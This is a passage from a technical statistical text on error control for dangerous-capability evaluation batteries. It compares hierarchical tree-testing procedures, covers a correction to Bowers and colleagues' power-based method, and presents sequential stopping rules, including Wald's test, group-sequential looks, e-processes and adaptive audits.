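The tree found an affected block four times as often as Hommel's procedure, but the two had different error rates. When false claims about colleges and cohorts are counted, the tree's FWER is above the 5% limit, while Hommel's is well below it.

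The layout also favoured the tree. Because the effects filled one college, the only boundary nulls were the other four colleges, and the affected college's test could pool 450 students. By the power formula, that test has a power of about 89%, but the overall test at the root has only about 30%, because the nine affected blocks are diluted among 44. In the simulation, the tree rejected the college's null in 37.4% of runs, which suggests that the root test limited the tree's power even with this layout.

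Larger effects remove the bottleneck, but more branches are then tested. In a single illustrative run with effects of 0.8 standard deviations, the tree procedure tested 18 of the 44 blocks and found four of the nine affected ones, while Hommel's procedure found one. The tree procedure also wrongly rejected the null for Schoolcraft College, which had no effects, and then reported two of its blocks as affected.

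Bowers and colleagues also ran the tree with stricter significance levels at each depth. This lowered the FWER over all nodes to 1.9%, and the tree still found an affected block in 16.7% of runs, about twice as often as Hommel's procedure. But they calculated those levels using too low a value for the error load, which measures how much of the tree the procedure is likely to reach. Correcting it would make the levels stricter and reduce detection. A more cautious version, meant to control the FWER wherever the effects fall in an irregular tree like this one, found an affected block in only 7.8% of runs, slightly less often than Hommel's procedure, even though its levels were also too lenient.

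## Setting the significance level at each depth

On the invented battery, the uncorrected tree can have an FWER as high as 26% because it runs every test at 0.05. Stricter levels below the root bring the rate back under 5%. The most cautious rule for choosing these levels assumes only that each test is valid by itself. A less cautious approach estimates how likely the developer is to reach each node and relaxes the levels at the unlikely ones, but several published results for this approach turned out to be wrong.

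### Levels in proportion to capabilities

Meinshausen's 2008 rule gives each node a level of 0.05 multiplied by the share of all capabilities the node covers. The root covers all nine and keeps 0.05. A domain covers three, so its level is 0.0167, and a single capability gets 0.0056. *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference* (2021) calls this "depth-wise Bonferroni". A domain alarm now requires 42 of 300 tasks to be solved instead of 40, and a capability alarm requires 19 of 100 instead of 16.

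The proof uses the boundary nulls, the true nulls whose parents are false. No two boundary nulls can cover the same capability. If they did, one would lie above the other in the tree, and since a group null is true only when everything beneath it is true, the lower one would have a true parent. All the boundary nulls together therefore cover at most nine capabilities. The developer wrongly rejects each one with a probability no higher than its level, and any false rejection involves at least one of them, so

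FWER ≤ Σ 0.05 × (capabilities under the boundary null)/9 ≤ 0.05

For the model that solves 60% of exploit tasks and exactly 10% of all other tasks, the boundary nulls are biology, autonomy and two cyber capabilities. They cover eight of the nine capabilities, so the FWER is at most 4.4%, compared with about 19% for the uncorrected tree. This bound requires no estimate of power and holds however the tests depend on each other, which matters because the root, domain and capability tests share tasks.

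The drawback is that the tree never lets the developer report a single capability that a flat Bonferroni correction would miss. Both test each capability at a level of 0.0056, but the tree also requires the root and domain tests to reject. The tree does help with claims about domains. With the whole-number cut-offs and a true rate of 13% on all nine capabilities, the developer reports at least one domain about two-thirds of the time, whereas the flat correction finds at least one capability about 41% of the time.

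Meinshausen also proposed a more powerful version. Once the developer has correctly rejected a domain, at least one of its capabilities must be above the threshold, so at most two of the three nulls can still be true. The domain's 0.0167 then has to cover only two possible errors, and each capability can be tested at 0.0083 instead of 0.0056. Meinshausen's published version is for trees with two branches at each node, where the level of the last layer doubles. With 100 tasks per capability, the cut-off stays at 19 solved tasks, because solving 18 gives a p-value of 0.0100. With more tasks, this version would make the tree's last layer less strict than Bonferroni.

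### Passing a level on after a rejection

Meinshausen's basic rule keeps the same significance levels however many hypotheses the developer has already rejected. Holm's procedure raises the level after each rejection, and the same idea works on a tree. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* replaces the nine in the denominator with the number of capabilities not yet rejected. After one capability alarm, the developer would test the remaining domains at 0.05 × 3/8, or 0.0188, and the remaining capabilities at 0.05/8.

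Goeman and Finos published a variant in 2012 called the inheritance procedure. *A sequential rejection testing method for high-dimensional regression with correlated variables* (2015) treats it as the most powerful of several improvements on Meinshausen's rule. It works like this:

1. The root starts with the whole 0.05.
2. When the developer rejects a node, its level passes to its children in proportion to the number of capabilities under each.
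3. When the developer has rejected a node and everything beneath it, that branch is extinct, and its share goes to the branches beside it.

Suppose the model solves 22, 20 and 18 tasks in the three cyber sets, and the root and cyber tests have both rejected. Each cyber capability starts with a level of 0.0056, which is enough to reject the first two. Network intrusion then inherits the whole cyber level of 0.0167. Its p-value is 0.0100, so the developer can report it too. Meinshausen's basic rule would stop at two capabilities. Holm's procedure on the nine p-values would also stop there, because Holm's third limit is 0.0071. Once all three cyber capabilities are rejected, biology and autonomy split the cyber level, and each rises from 0.0167 to 0.025.

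The third step has to wait until a branch is completely rejected. Bowers and colleagues show that the FWER is not controlled in trees with three or more layers if Holm's procedure is applied within each layer, so that one domain's rejection immediately loosens the limit for the next. With two branches at each node and a single path of false nulls, the FWER is then at least 7.4%.

The battery has the same problem. If a model has two very strong capabilities in biology, two in cyber and none in autonomy, Holm's procedure would test autonomy at the full 0.05, because the other two domains have been rejected. It would then test the one remaining capability in each of those domains at 0.0167. The three levels add up to 0.083, and the FWER is about 8.1% if the tests are independent. Under the inheritance procedure, neither biology nor cyber is extinct, so autonomy stays at 0.0167 and the three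 levels add up to exactly 0.05.

In practice the procedure mostly adds findings about groups of blocks. Bowers and colleagues applied it to 25 randomised trials of support for college students, run by the research organisation MDRC. It rejected 66 nulls, 32 of them for single blocks of students, while Hommel's procedure rejected the nulls for 34 single blocks. On wide trees it can fall further behind Hommel's procedure in finding single blocks. In the simulated Detroit trial with 44 blocks, it found an average of 0.04 affected blocks per run and Hommel's procedure found 0.09, because each block starts with only 1/44 of the significance level and can be tested only after the nulls for its college and cohort are rejected.

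### The error load and levels based on power

Bowers and colleagues tried to recover power for single blocks by raising the level at nodes the developer may never reach, since a test that is never run cannot raise a false alarm. If the developer has only a 50% chance of reaching a node, they argue, the test there is half as likely to raise a false alarm as one that is always run, so its level can be twice as high.

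Their measure is the error load, the estimated path power summed over all nodes below the root. In a regular tree, where every node has the same number of branches *k* and every node in a layer has the same estimated power, the load of layer *ℓ* is

G_*ℓ* = *k*^(*ℓ* − 1) × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_(*ℓ* − 1)

where θ₁ is the estimated power of the root test, θ₂ that of a test in the second layer, and so on. The load can be read as the number of tests the developer expects to run in that layer. It depends only on the design of the battery and an assumed effect, so the developer can calculate it before testing.

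If the true rate is 13% on every capability in the battery, the power formula gives 0.91 for the root test and 0.53 for a domain test. The load is then 3 × 0.91, or about 2.7, for the domains and 9 × 0.91 × 0.53, or about 4.4, for the capabilities. Each layer's significance level is 0.05 divided by its load, capped at 0.05, which gives about 0.018 for domains and 0.011 for capabilities.

The proof that these levels control the FWER starts from a single boundary null. A domain is reached with a probability of at most θ₁ and then wrongly rejected with a probability of 0.05/(3θ₁), and the power cancels to leave 0.05/3. For a capability the same cancellation leaves 0.05/9. Now let *a* be the number of domains whose nulls are false, and *b* the number of capabilities whose nulls are false. There are 3 − *a* boundary nulls among the domains. The *a* false domains have 3*a* capabilities between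 them, of which 3*a* − *b* are boundary nulls. Adding everything up,

FWER ≤ 0.05 × [(3 − *a*)/3 + (3*a* − *b*)/9] = 0.05 × (1 − *b*/9)

The number of false domains cancels, so the bound does not depend on how the dangerous capabilities are spread. In deeper trees, each layer cancels part of the one above it in the same way, so the sum telescopes. This gives the same bound as Meinshausen's rule, which is 0.05 times the share of capabilities whose nulls are true.

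The cancellation works only if all nodes in a layer have the same path power. Bowers and colleagues give a small irregular tree where it fails. One of the root's two branches has a real effect and three children, and the other has no effect and one child. Most of the possible errors are under the branch the developer is likely to open, but the load averages over both branches. In 100,000 simulations, the FWER was 5.5%.

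For irregular trees they therefore add budget weights. The developer divides the 0.05 among the layers in advance, for instance half to domains and half to capabilities, and then divides each layer's part by its load. This brought the FWER in the example down to 2.7%. But the weights take back most of what the power estimates gained, as the levels for the invented battery show:

| Rule | Domain level | Tasks needed of 300 | Capability level | Tasks needed of 100 |
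|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.050 | 40 | 0.050 | 16 |
| Meinshausen's basic rule | 0.0167 | 42 | 0.0056 | 19 |
| Power-based, planned for 13% | 0.018 | 42 | 0.011 | 18 |
| Power-based with equal budget weights | 0.0091 | 44 | 0.0057 | 19 |

With equal weights, the power-based levels are stricter than Meinshausen's for domains and nearly the same for capabilities. His rule also handles domains of different sizes without weights, so a developer with six biology capabilities and three in each other domain has little reason to use the budget version.

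On the regular battery, the power-based levels lower the cut-off for a capability from 19 solved tasks to 18. For a capability with a true rate of 20%, this raises the chance of reaching the cut-off from 64% to 73%, before allowing for the tests above it. In the earlier example, where the model solved 22, 18 and 13 cyber tasks, the developer could report exploit development, with 18 solved tasks, under the power-based levels but not under Meinshausen's rule, the inheritance procedure or Holm's procedure.

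### What happens if the model is better than planned

The proof assumes that the developer has not underestimated the power of any test whose null is false. This is awkward for a dangerous-capability battery, which is meant to find out whether a model is much stronger than expected.

For the model that solves 60% of exploit tasks, the root and cyber tests reject nearly every time, not 91% and 53% of the time as planned. If the other eight capabilities are exactly at the threshold, the four boundary nulls have a combined false-alarm rate of about 5.8%, assuming independent tests with exact levels. The worst case is one very strong capability in each domain, which exposes six capabilities at 0.011 each and gives an FWER of 6.6%.

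These excesses are small. The probability of rejecting a true null never exceeds its level, so the sum of the boundary nulls' levels is an upper bound on the FWER that requires no power estimates. For this schedule, the bound is 6.8%. Some developers may accept that in exchange for using one task per capability, but they should then describe the procedure as controlling the FWER at 6.8%.

To be safe against any model, the developer would have to assume that every test above a null always rejects. The loads then become 3 and 9, and the levels become 0.0167 and 0.0056, the same as under Meinshausen's rule. Bowers and colleagues note that if all tests in a layer of a regular tree share one level, no looser set of levels is safe in the worst case. The power-based schedule can therefore use looser levels only by assuming that some tests will fail to reject.

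A smaller error remains even when the assumed effect is right, because the load is calculated by multiplying the separate powers, which ignores shared tasks. Accounting for shared tasks raises the load for the capabilities from 4.4 to about 4.7. The cut-off stays at 18 tasks here, but a difference of this size could move it in a larger battery.

### When no adjustment would be needed

If the total load is at most 1, the same reasoning suggests that the developer can run every test at 0.05, because each boundary null adds at most 0.05 times its path power and the path powers sum to at most 1. Bowers and colleagues call this natural gating, and it was the tree's main practical attraction in earlier versions of their paper.

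The condition is very restrictive because the second layer alone contributes *k*θ₁, which limits the power of the root test to 1/*k*. The root test must therefore miss a real effect at least two-thirds of the time with three domains, and at least nine times out of ten with ten domains.

Deeper layers make the condition stricter. In the battery, the total load reaches 1 at an assumed rate of about 10.9% on every capability, where the root test rejects only 24% of the time. At the planned rate of 13%, the total is about 7.1. The load also grows from one layer to the next whenever a test's power is above 1/*k*. Domain tests in the battery have a power of 0.53, so the load rises from 2.7 to 4.4. A developer who wants a sensitive battery will nearly always need an adjustment.

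Bowers and colleagues checked the threshold with a simulation in which only one path carries an effect. It used a binary tree with 2,000 participants and three layers below the root, so that each of those layers had exactly one boundary null. They increased the effect step by step and ran 10,000 simulations at each. The realised load counts only the boundary nulls, while the worst-case load is the one the developer can calculate in advance, which counts every node:

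| Effect, in standard deviations | Realised load | Worst-case load | FWER, no adjustment | FWER, power-based levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.41 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 2.42 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.76 | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.15 | 1.76 | 6.14 | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.20 | 2.41 | 9.79 | 11.7% | 4.4% |

The unadjusted FWER is close to 0.05 times the realised load in every row, and it passes 5% when that load passes about 1. But the developer cannot know the realised load, because it depends on which nulls are false. When the worst-case load passes 1, the tree's unadjusted FWER is still well below 5%.

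Three larger scenarios show the consequences of this gap. In each, all the effects filled one branch directly below the root. Scenarios A and B are the earlier simulations on a binary tree with 256 end nodes, and scenario C is the earlier simulation on a tree with four branches at each node and 64 end nodes.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants per end node | 10 | 100 | 100 |
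| Realised load | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Worst-case load | about 19 | about 354 | about 83 |
| FWER, no adjustment | 4.8% | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| FWER, power-based levels | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| FWER, inheritance | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Affected end nodes found, no adjustment | 0.00 | 19.55 | 8.08 |
| Affected end nodes found, power-based levels | 0.00 | 1.02 | 3.19 |
| Affected end nodes found, inheritance | 0.00 | 0.77 | 3.32 |
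| Affected end nodes found, Hommel | 0.03 | 5.15 | 3.35 |

In scenario B, the worst-case load is 354, so an analyst following Bowers and colleagues' advance check would adjust, and would then find a fifth as many effects as with Hommel's procedure. Bowers and colleagues present the scenario as a case where adjusting would only waste power, but the unadjusted tree is the right choice only for someone who already knows that all the effects lie in one branch, which a developer testing a new model does not know.

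In scenario C the unadjusted tree fails, and both corrected trees are slightly worse than Hommel's procedure at finding single end nodes. The paper states that the power-based levels beat the inheritance procedure in all three scenarios, but its table shows the inheritance procedure slightly ahead in scenario C, with 9.16 affected nodes of all kinds against 9.03. Both corrected trees remain useful for groups. In scenario A, where no single end node has enough participants to be detectable, the power-based tree still correctly rejects an average of 3.87 group nulls.

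The unadjusted tree controls false positives less well when effects are scattered. Bowers and colleagues also simulated a trial modelled on the National Job Corps Study, an evaluation of a US job-training programme, with 99 centres in nine regions and effects in 69 of the centres. The unadjusted tree had an FWER of 36.2%. With power-based levels, the FWER fell to 0.7%, but the tree detected an average of only 0.59 affected centres per run, compared with 0.95 for Hommel's procedure. The tree also detected 1.25 affected regions per run, which Hommel's procedure cannot do when it tests only centres.

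### A false alarm that becomes likelier once the root has rejected

Every result that uses the load depends on one more condition. To discount a null by the chance of reaching it, the proofs split the probability of a false alarm into two factors:

P(false alarm at a node) = P(reaching it) × P(rejecting it, once reached)

They then assume that the second factor is no larger than the node's level. This assumption, called conditional validity, means that a true null is rejected no more often than its level even after its ancestors have been rejected. An ordinary valid test keeps the rejection rate within the level only on average over all possible results, including those where the developer never reaches the node. Meinshausen's proof doesn't split the probability into factors, so it requires only ordinary validity.

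When tests share data, the condition can fail, because a lucky run on the biology tasks helps both the root test and the biology test to reject. In the normal approximation for the battery, this is how often a true biology null would be rejected at the 0.05 level once the root test has rejected:

| Power of the root test | Biology false-alarm rate after the root rejects |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 30% | 13% |
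| 91% | 5.5% |

The inflation shrinks as the root test becomes more powerful, because a rejection that was nearly certain anyway is little evidence of luck. Bowers and colleagues defend their method with this argument. For three branches and a very weak root test, their approximation puts the inflation at 3.9 times the level, while the direct calculation gives 5.9 times. The approximation is too low because it treats the root result as landing exactly on its cut-off instead of anywhere beyond it.

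The inflation is largest where the root test is weak, which is also where natural gating is supposed to apply. Suppose a developer tests only the root and the three domains, and the model has a true rate of 20% on exploit development and 10% on everything else. The root test then has 30% power and the load is about 0.9, so no adjustment is needed under the load rule. But the chance of a false alarm for biology or autonomy is about 7.5% in the normal approximation, and still about 5.8% with the actual whole-number cut-offs. So a load below 1 doesn't guarantee control when the tests use pooled counts on shared tasks.

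None of the threshold simulations could have revealed this, because Bowers and colleagues drew parent and child p-values independently, which guarantees conditional validity.

They propose a safety factor for cases where the condition may fail. The developer guesses the largest combined error from shared data and underestimated power, then divides every significance level by it. They thought a factor of 2 was unlikely in their trials because a single block contributes only a small share of the students in the groups above it. That reasoning does not apply to the battery, where each domain supplies a third of the root's tasks. A developer could also make the condition true by using different tasks for each layer, but every test would then have fewer tasks.

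### The correction of August 2026

An anonymous referee at the *Annals of Applied Statistics* found errors in earlier versions of the paper. Bowers and colleagues confirmed each error and, in an annotated version issued on 18 August 2026, withdrew or reversed several of their main results.

The first error concerns the loads. The earlier claim was that all 25 MDRC trials had loads between 0.025 and 0.051, far below 1, so that none needed any adjustment. The computer code had gone wrong in four ways:

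- It multiplied each node's path power by the node's own chance of rejecting, and included the root in the sum.
- It used statistical weights in place of the number of students.
- It calculated one-sided power for two-sided tests.
- It counted only the part of the tree that the procedure had reached, not the whole planned tree.

In 14 of the trials, the procedure never got past the root, so the reported "load" was just the root test's chance of rejecting. The corrected loads range from 1.12 to 40.9 at an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a common planning value for such trials. Every load exceeds 1, so the claim that these trials need no adjustment is false. At the effect size used in the main comparison, the correction raises the load from 8.85 to 37.3 for the simulated Detroit trial and from 5.5 to 38.2 for the Job Corps design. The detection rates published for the adjusted tree are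 therefore probably too high in both.

The second error concerns pruning, which meant recalculating the load after each layer without the branches where testing had stopped, then relaxing the levels for the remaining branches. In the battery, if only cyber survived, the load for the capability layer would fall from 4.4 to about 1.5. The theorem meant to justify this is false. In an exact calculation, a case that met all its stated conditions, including conditional validity, had an FWER of 6.3%. A related result, which allowed the analyst to return to 0.05 once few branches were left, also fails.

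The notice does not identify the faulty step, but one step in the printed proof cannot be right. It treats the results of the earlier layers as known, yet still discounts each surviving null by the chance of reaching it, which is 1 once the analyst knows that testing has reached that node. The pruned procedure's FWER of 5.8% in the Job Corps simulation had already been a warning sign. The authors had attributed the excess to simulation noise and now attribute it to the theorem's failure. They had also checked the algebra of their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, but they had not formalised the faulty step.

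The third change removes the reported advantage over Hommel's procedure in the real trials. The unadjusted tree detected 42 blocks and Hommel's procedure detected 34. With properly corrected levels, at most 33 of the 42 detections can remain, so Hommel's procedure may detect more. The number of groups detected cannot rise either. The authors are recalculating the comparison.

Weak control is unaffected, because it needs only a valid root test. The budget-weighted schedule without pruning passed the same exact calculation that refuted the pruning theorem, but one check doesn't prove that the schedule works in general, and the schedule's proof still relies on conditional validity. The paper leaves open whether its own randomisation tests meet that condition. Separate blocks make one branch's result independent of its neighbours', but every test higher up includes the same students.

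Bowers and colleagues have promised a fully corrected version, but it does not appear to have been published as of early October 2026. Meinshausen's rule and the inheritance procedure do not depend on that correction, because neither uses power estimates or conditional validity. For a battery as small as nine capabilities, they are the safer way to report both domains and single capabilities. A developer who needs to report only single capabilities can use Holm's procedure without a tree.

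## Deciding when to stop collecting attempts

The tree stopping rule determines which hypotheses a developer tests, while a trial stopping rule determines how many attempts the developer collects before reaching a verdict. The calculations so far have mostly assumed 100 attempts per capability, whatever the early results. Collecting all 100 is wasteful if the model solves 25 of the first 40 exploit tasks or fails the first 60, especially when each attempt takes hours of computing or needs an expert to grade it. A developer can stop early and still control errors, but only if the error calculation allows for it from the start.

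### How repeated looks inflate errors

Suppose the developer runs the clearance test on exploit development and recalculates the p-value after every attempt, planning to clear the capability as soon as it reaches 0.05 or lower. Within 100 attempts this can first happen at only five points. The table follows a model whose true success rate is exactly 10%:

| Attempts | Successes allowed | False-clearance rate if this were the only look | Chance that the developer has cleared the capability by now |
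|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 11.5% |

The false-positive rate at each look stays within its set level, but across all the looks the developer has an 11.5% chance of wrongly clearing the capability, compared with 2.4% for a single look after all 100 attempts. If all nine capabilities had a true rate of 10%, the developer would wrongly clear at least one about two times in three. The risk grows with more attempts. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who keeps checking a p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null eventually.

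### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It compares two specific success rates and updates the comparison after every attempt. For a clearance, these could be the 10% threshold and a rate of 2% that the developer would consider safe. After *n* attempts with *k* successes, the likelihood ratio is

(0.02/0.10)^*k* × (0.98/0.90)^(*n* − *k*)

Each failed task multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.09, and each solved task divides it by five. Let α be the accepted chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 10%, and β the accepted chance of not clearing one whose true success rate is 2%. The developer clears the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stops without clearing it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise makes another attempt. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the two boundaries are 18 and about 0.105.

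The developer can turn these into a schedule. They clear the capability after 34 attempts with no successes, 54 with one, 74 with two or 94 with three. They give up on clearing it if the second success comes by attempt 13, the third by attempt 33, the fourth by attempt 53 or the fifth by attempt 73.

The fixed plan for the same two error levels takes 76 attempts and allows three successes:

| True success rate | Fixed plan: cleared | Sequential test: cleared | Sequential test: average attempts |
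|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93% | 94% | 50 |
| 5% | 47% | 49% | 59 |
| 10% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 30 |

Wald's formula gives a lower average of about 46 attempts for the 2% model because it assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a boundary, when it usually jumps past one. The formula divides the expected log-ratio at stopping, 2.38, by the average gain per attempt, 0.051. The reduction from the fixed plan is 39% by the formula and 34% by exact calculation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent, which fits the formula's figure.

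The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, midway between safe and dangerous in this test, the result is still undecided after 100 attempts about 15% of the time. A developer with only 100 tasks has to stop there and treat the capability as not cleared. Stopping at 100 lowers the chance of clearing a model with a 2% success rate to 90%, but it also lowers the false-clearance rate from 5.2% to 4.9%. The rate slightly exceeds 5% without this limit because Wald's boundaries are approximations.

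A developer can get part of the saving without a sequential test. Under the 76-attempt plan, they can stop at the fourth success, because no later result could change the verdict. Stopping there cuts the average to 39 attempts for a model that succeeds 10% of the time, without affecting the error rate, but it saves almost no attempts when the model is safe.

### Looking at results in batches

Checking after every attempt is impractical when a developer runs many tasks in parallel. Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, allow a few looks at preset points and divide the error level among them. For the battery, the developer could look after 50 attempts and again after 100, and would clear a capability with at most one success by the first look or at most four in total by the second. A model with a 10% success rate would be cleared at one of the two looks 4.8% of the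 time, which is within the 0.05 level. A model with a 2% success rate would be cleared at the first look 74% of the time, which lowers its average to 63 attempts.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this idea in machine learning. It compares reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error and whose scores vary from one training run to the next. In the paper's survey of 18 conference papers from 2022 that used a standard set of simulated robot tasks, 11 relied on only three to five runs. AdaStop collects scores for each agent in batches, up to a fixed number of batches, and looks at the results after each one. Each look gets an equal share of the error level. At each look, AdaStop shuffles the scores between agents to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. With more than two agents,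 it also corrects for the number of comparisons.

In a comparison of two well-known agents, AdaStop had 82% power with an average of about 12 scores per agent and a maximum of 20. Standard fixed-size tests needed 15 scores for 80% power. Pairs that performed equally ran to the maximum number of scores, because the basic version of AdaStop can stop early only when it finds a difference. A developer with a mostly safe model would therefore save little with this rule, and needs one that can also stop early to clear the model.

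AdaStop also has strong control of the FWER only for the null that two agents have identical score distributions. For the null that their average scores are equal, its guarantee is approximate and applies to large samples. Mathieu and colleagues simulated agents with equal averages but differently shaped distributions. At a nominal 5%, the test wrongly found a difference nearly 10% of the time in one case and about 20% in another, where one agent usually scored slightly below its average but occasionally did very well. Pass/fail tests against a fixed threshold avoid this problem because the success rate describes the whole distribution.

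### Evidence that survives any stopping rule

Wald's test and group-sequential designs both fix the stopping rule in advance. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the developer can check at any time, and they can stop collecting attempts for any reason. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process.

As with e-values, think of a gambler who bets one dollar, here against the null that the model's success rate is at least 10%. Each failed task multiplies the money by 0.98/0.90, and each solved task multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

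0.9 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

so the game is fair. At higher rates the gambler loses on average. No rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable, so the expected amount at quitting is at most one dollar. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20 and manages to do so with probability *P*. The expected amount is then at least 20*P*, so *P* cannot exceed 1/20. The same argument for any level α gives Ville's inequality:

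P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This bound covers every stopping time at once. The developer can therefore stop when the money runs out, continue after a near miss or write another 100 tasks, and the false-clearance rate at a threshold of 20 is still at most 5%.

In exchange, the boundary is stricter. With no successes, clearing the capability takes 36 attempts instead of 29, and with one success it takes 56 instead of 46. The number of extra attempts also depends on the bet. A gambler who bets that the true rate is zero would reach $20 after 29 straight failures, the same number as in the fixed plan, but would lose everything at the first success.

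With a limit of 100 tasks per capability, the four rules compare as follows. The last column assumes that the nine tests are independent:

| Rule | False clearance at 10% | Clears one capability at 2% | Average attempts at 2% | Clears all nine at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look after 100 attempts | 2.4% | 95% | 100 | 63% |
| Two looks, after 50 and 100 | 4.8% | 96% | 63 | 67% |
| Wald's test, cut off at 100 | 4.9% | 90% | 49 | 37% |
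| E-process, threshold 20 | 4.3% | 91% | 55 | 42% |

The two-look plan does better than the single look on every measure except the false-clearance rate, which is higher but still within the limit. It improves on the single look by using error allowance that a single look at 100 attempts leaves unused because its cut-off must be a whole number. For a battery with a fixed number of tasks, it is probably the best of the four. An e-process is worth its extra attempts when the developer cannot say in advance how many tasks they will run, or when outside evaluators may later add tasks of their own.

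### Audits that follow the evidence

Red-teamers, who search for ways to make a model fail, rarely fix their tests in advance. They try something, see what happens and probe further where the model looks weak. Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to draw valid conclusions from this kind of search. They set up two competing nulls:

- The model's null is that the model meets a minimum average score on every sufficiently common type of input. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found a failure.
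- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will, within a set budget, settle on types of input where the model falls short. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this audit.

At each step the auditor picks a type of input, draws a case from it and updates an e-process against the model's null. The auditor may change the bets along the way, as long as each bet uses only earlier results. Once the budget is used up, a second e-process starts against the auditor's null. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 1/α. The two nulls cannot both be true, because an auditor cannot find failures in a model that has none, so the dual test needs no correction for running two tests.

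An auditor who has found no failure has to use the whole budget before rejecting the null, because the next attempt might still find one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can have power above its error level before the budget runs out. A larger budget makes the audit more demanding.

Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated results for a model that was weak in chemistry to varying degrees. The null hypothesis was that the model's accuracy was at least 85% on every group making up at least 5% of the questions, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. Across 100 repetitions of each setting, auditors that adapted their sampling to earlier results found failures much more often than auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance. The best method also allowed for a learning period by spreading its bets over many possible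 starting points. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start needed only 15 to 25 questions.

The second experiment was an audit of a real system that extracts social circumstances, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, yet it concentrated on the ones where the system was least accurate.

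The dual test is more trustworthy for finding failures than for ruling them out. In the science experiment, auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had real weaknesses. These passes were statistically valid because each model had passed that particular audit, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. A pass shows only that, at some point after the budget ran out, the auditor was testing a type of input where the model was good enough. The two null hypotheses become exact opposites only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the auditor is sure to find any failure eventually.

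For a dangerous-capability battery, the equivalent failure would be a type of task that the model solves more than 10% of the time. An adaptive audit could flag such a failure after few attempts. Passing the audit would be a much weaker result than a clearance, which puts an upper bound on the model's success rate no matter who runs the test.

A developer can apply the dual design to a single capability by running an alarm e-process and a clearance e-process on the same attempts. Unless the true rate is exactly 10%, only one of the two null hypotheses is true, so both thresholds can stay at 20.

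### Closed testing while results come in

A developer who runs a separate e-process for each of nine capabilities still needs a correction to make separate claims about them. The simplest is Bonferroni, which raises the threshold from 20 to 180 and the length of the spotless record needed to reach it from 36 attempts to 61. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, combine closed testing with e-processes to avoid some of this increase. They give every joint hypothesis its own e-process, reject the hypothesis once its e-process reaches 1/α, and report a capability when every joint hypothesis that includes it has been rejected. A rejection stands even if the evidence later weakens.

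The FWER is at most α at every stopping time, whichever nulls are true. Under the closure principle, a true null can be rejected only if the e-process for the group of all true nulls has reached 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most α. The developer needs no further correction for the number of joint hypotheses or the number of times it looks at the data.

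Each joint e-process combines the likelihood ratios of the capabilities in the group. Averaging them works best when only one null in the group is false, and multiplying them works best when all are. Nobody knows in advance how many are false, so Dubey and Huo use a weighted mixture of products over every subset. If the model has failed every task on all nine capabilities, the closed test clears all of them after 36 attempts each, the same number each would need if tested alone. If the model has failed every task on only one capability and the others show no sign of being safe, clearing that capability takes 65 attempts, slightly more than with Bonferroni. Pooling can speed up the claim that at least one null in a group is false, but it cannot give a single capability more power than the best test of its own results at the uncorrected level.

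Multiplying evidence requires the capabilities' results to be independent. Without that assumption, Dubey and Huo recommend averaging, which is valid under any dependence if each capability's own e-process remains valid given all the results so far. For the nine capabilities, averaging takes 36 and 61 attempts in the two cases above, so a developer who suspects shared faults can use it there without needing more attempts.

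A developer who knows the maximum number of attempts can also use a lower threshold than 1/α. Dubey and Huo calculated such thresholds for simulated cancer trials that test one drug on several types of tumour. The thresholds were 40–52% below 1/α. In the ten-tumour design, with a nominal FWER of 5%, the highest simulated FWER was 4.4% with the lower thresholds and 2.0% with 1/α. The closed test reached its first correct finding with 31% fewer patient outcomes than a Bonferroni rule that allowed only a few planned looks (median over 41 scenarios).

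Dubey and Huo also replayed comparisons of older language models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, divided into ten groups of questions. They scored 161 randomly chosen questions from each group. The null hypothesis for each group was that the larger model was no more accurate than the smaller one across all the group's questions. For a pair of GPT-2 models, they found an improvement in nine groups with the mixture, eight with averaging and four with Bonferroni. Concluding that accuracy had improved in at least one group took 55% fewer questions than they had scored. For a pair of GPT-Neo models with a larger difference in accuracy, they found an improvement in all ten groups with the mixture, and the reduction was 80%. They had scored all the questions before the replays, so these figures show how much early stopping would have reduced the number needed. The true differences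 are unknown, so the replays cannot measure error rates.

### Both stopping rules in one battery

A developer can run the tree and the e-processes together. For alarms, the bet reverses. Against the null that the success rate is at most 10%, with 20% as the alternative, each solved task doubles the money and each failed task multiplies it by 0.8/0.9. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run one randomly chosen task from each capability and update the nine e-processes.
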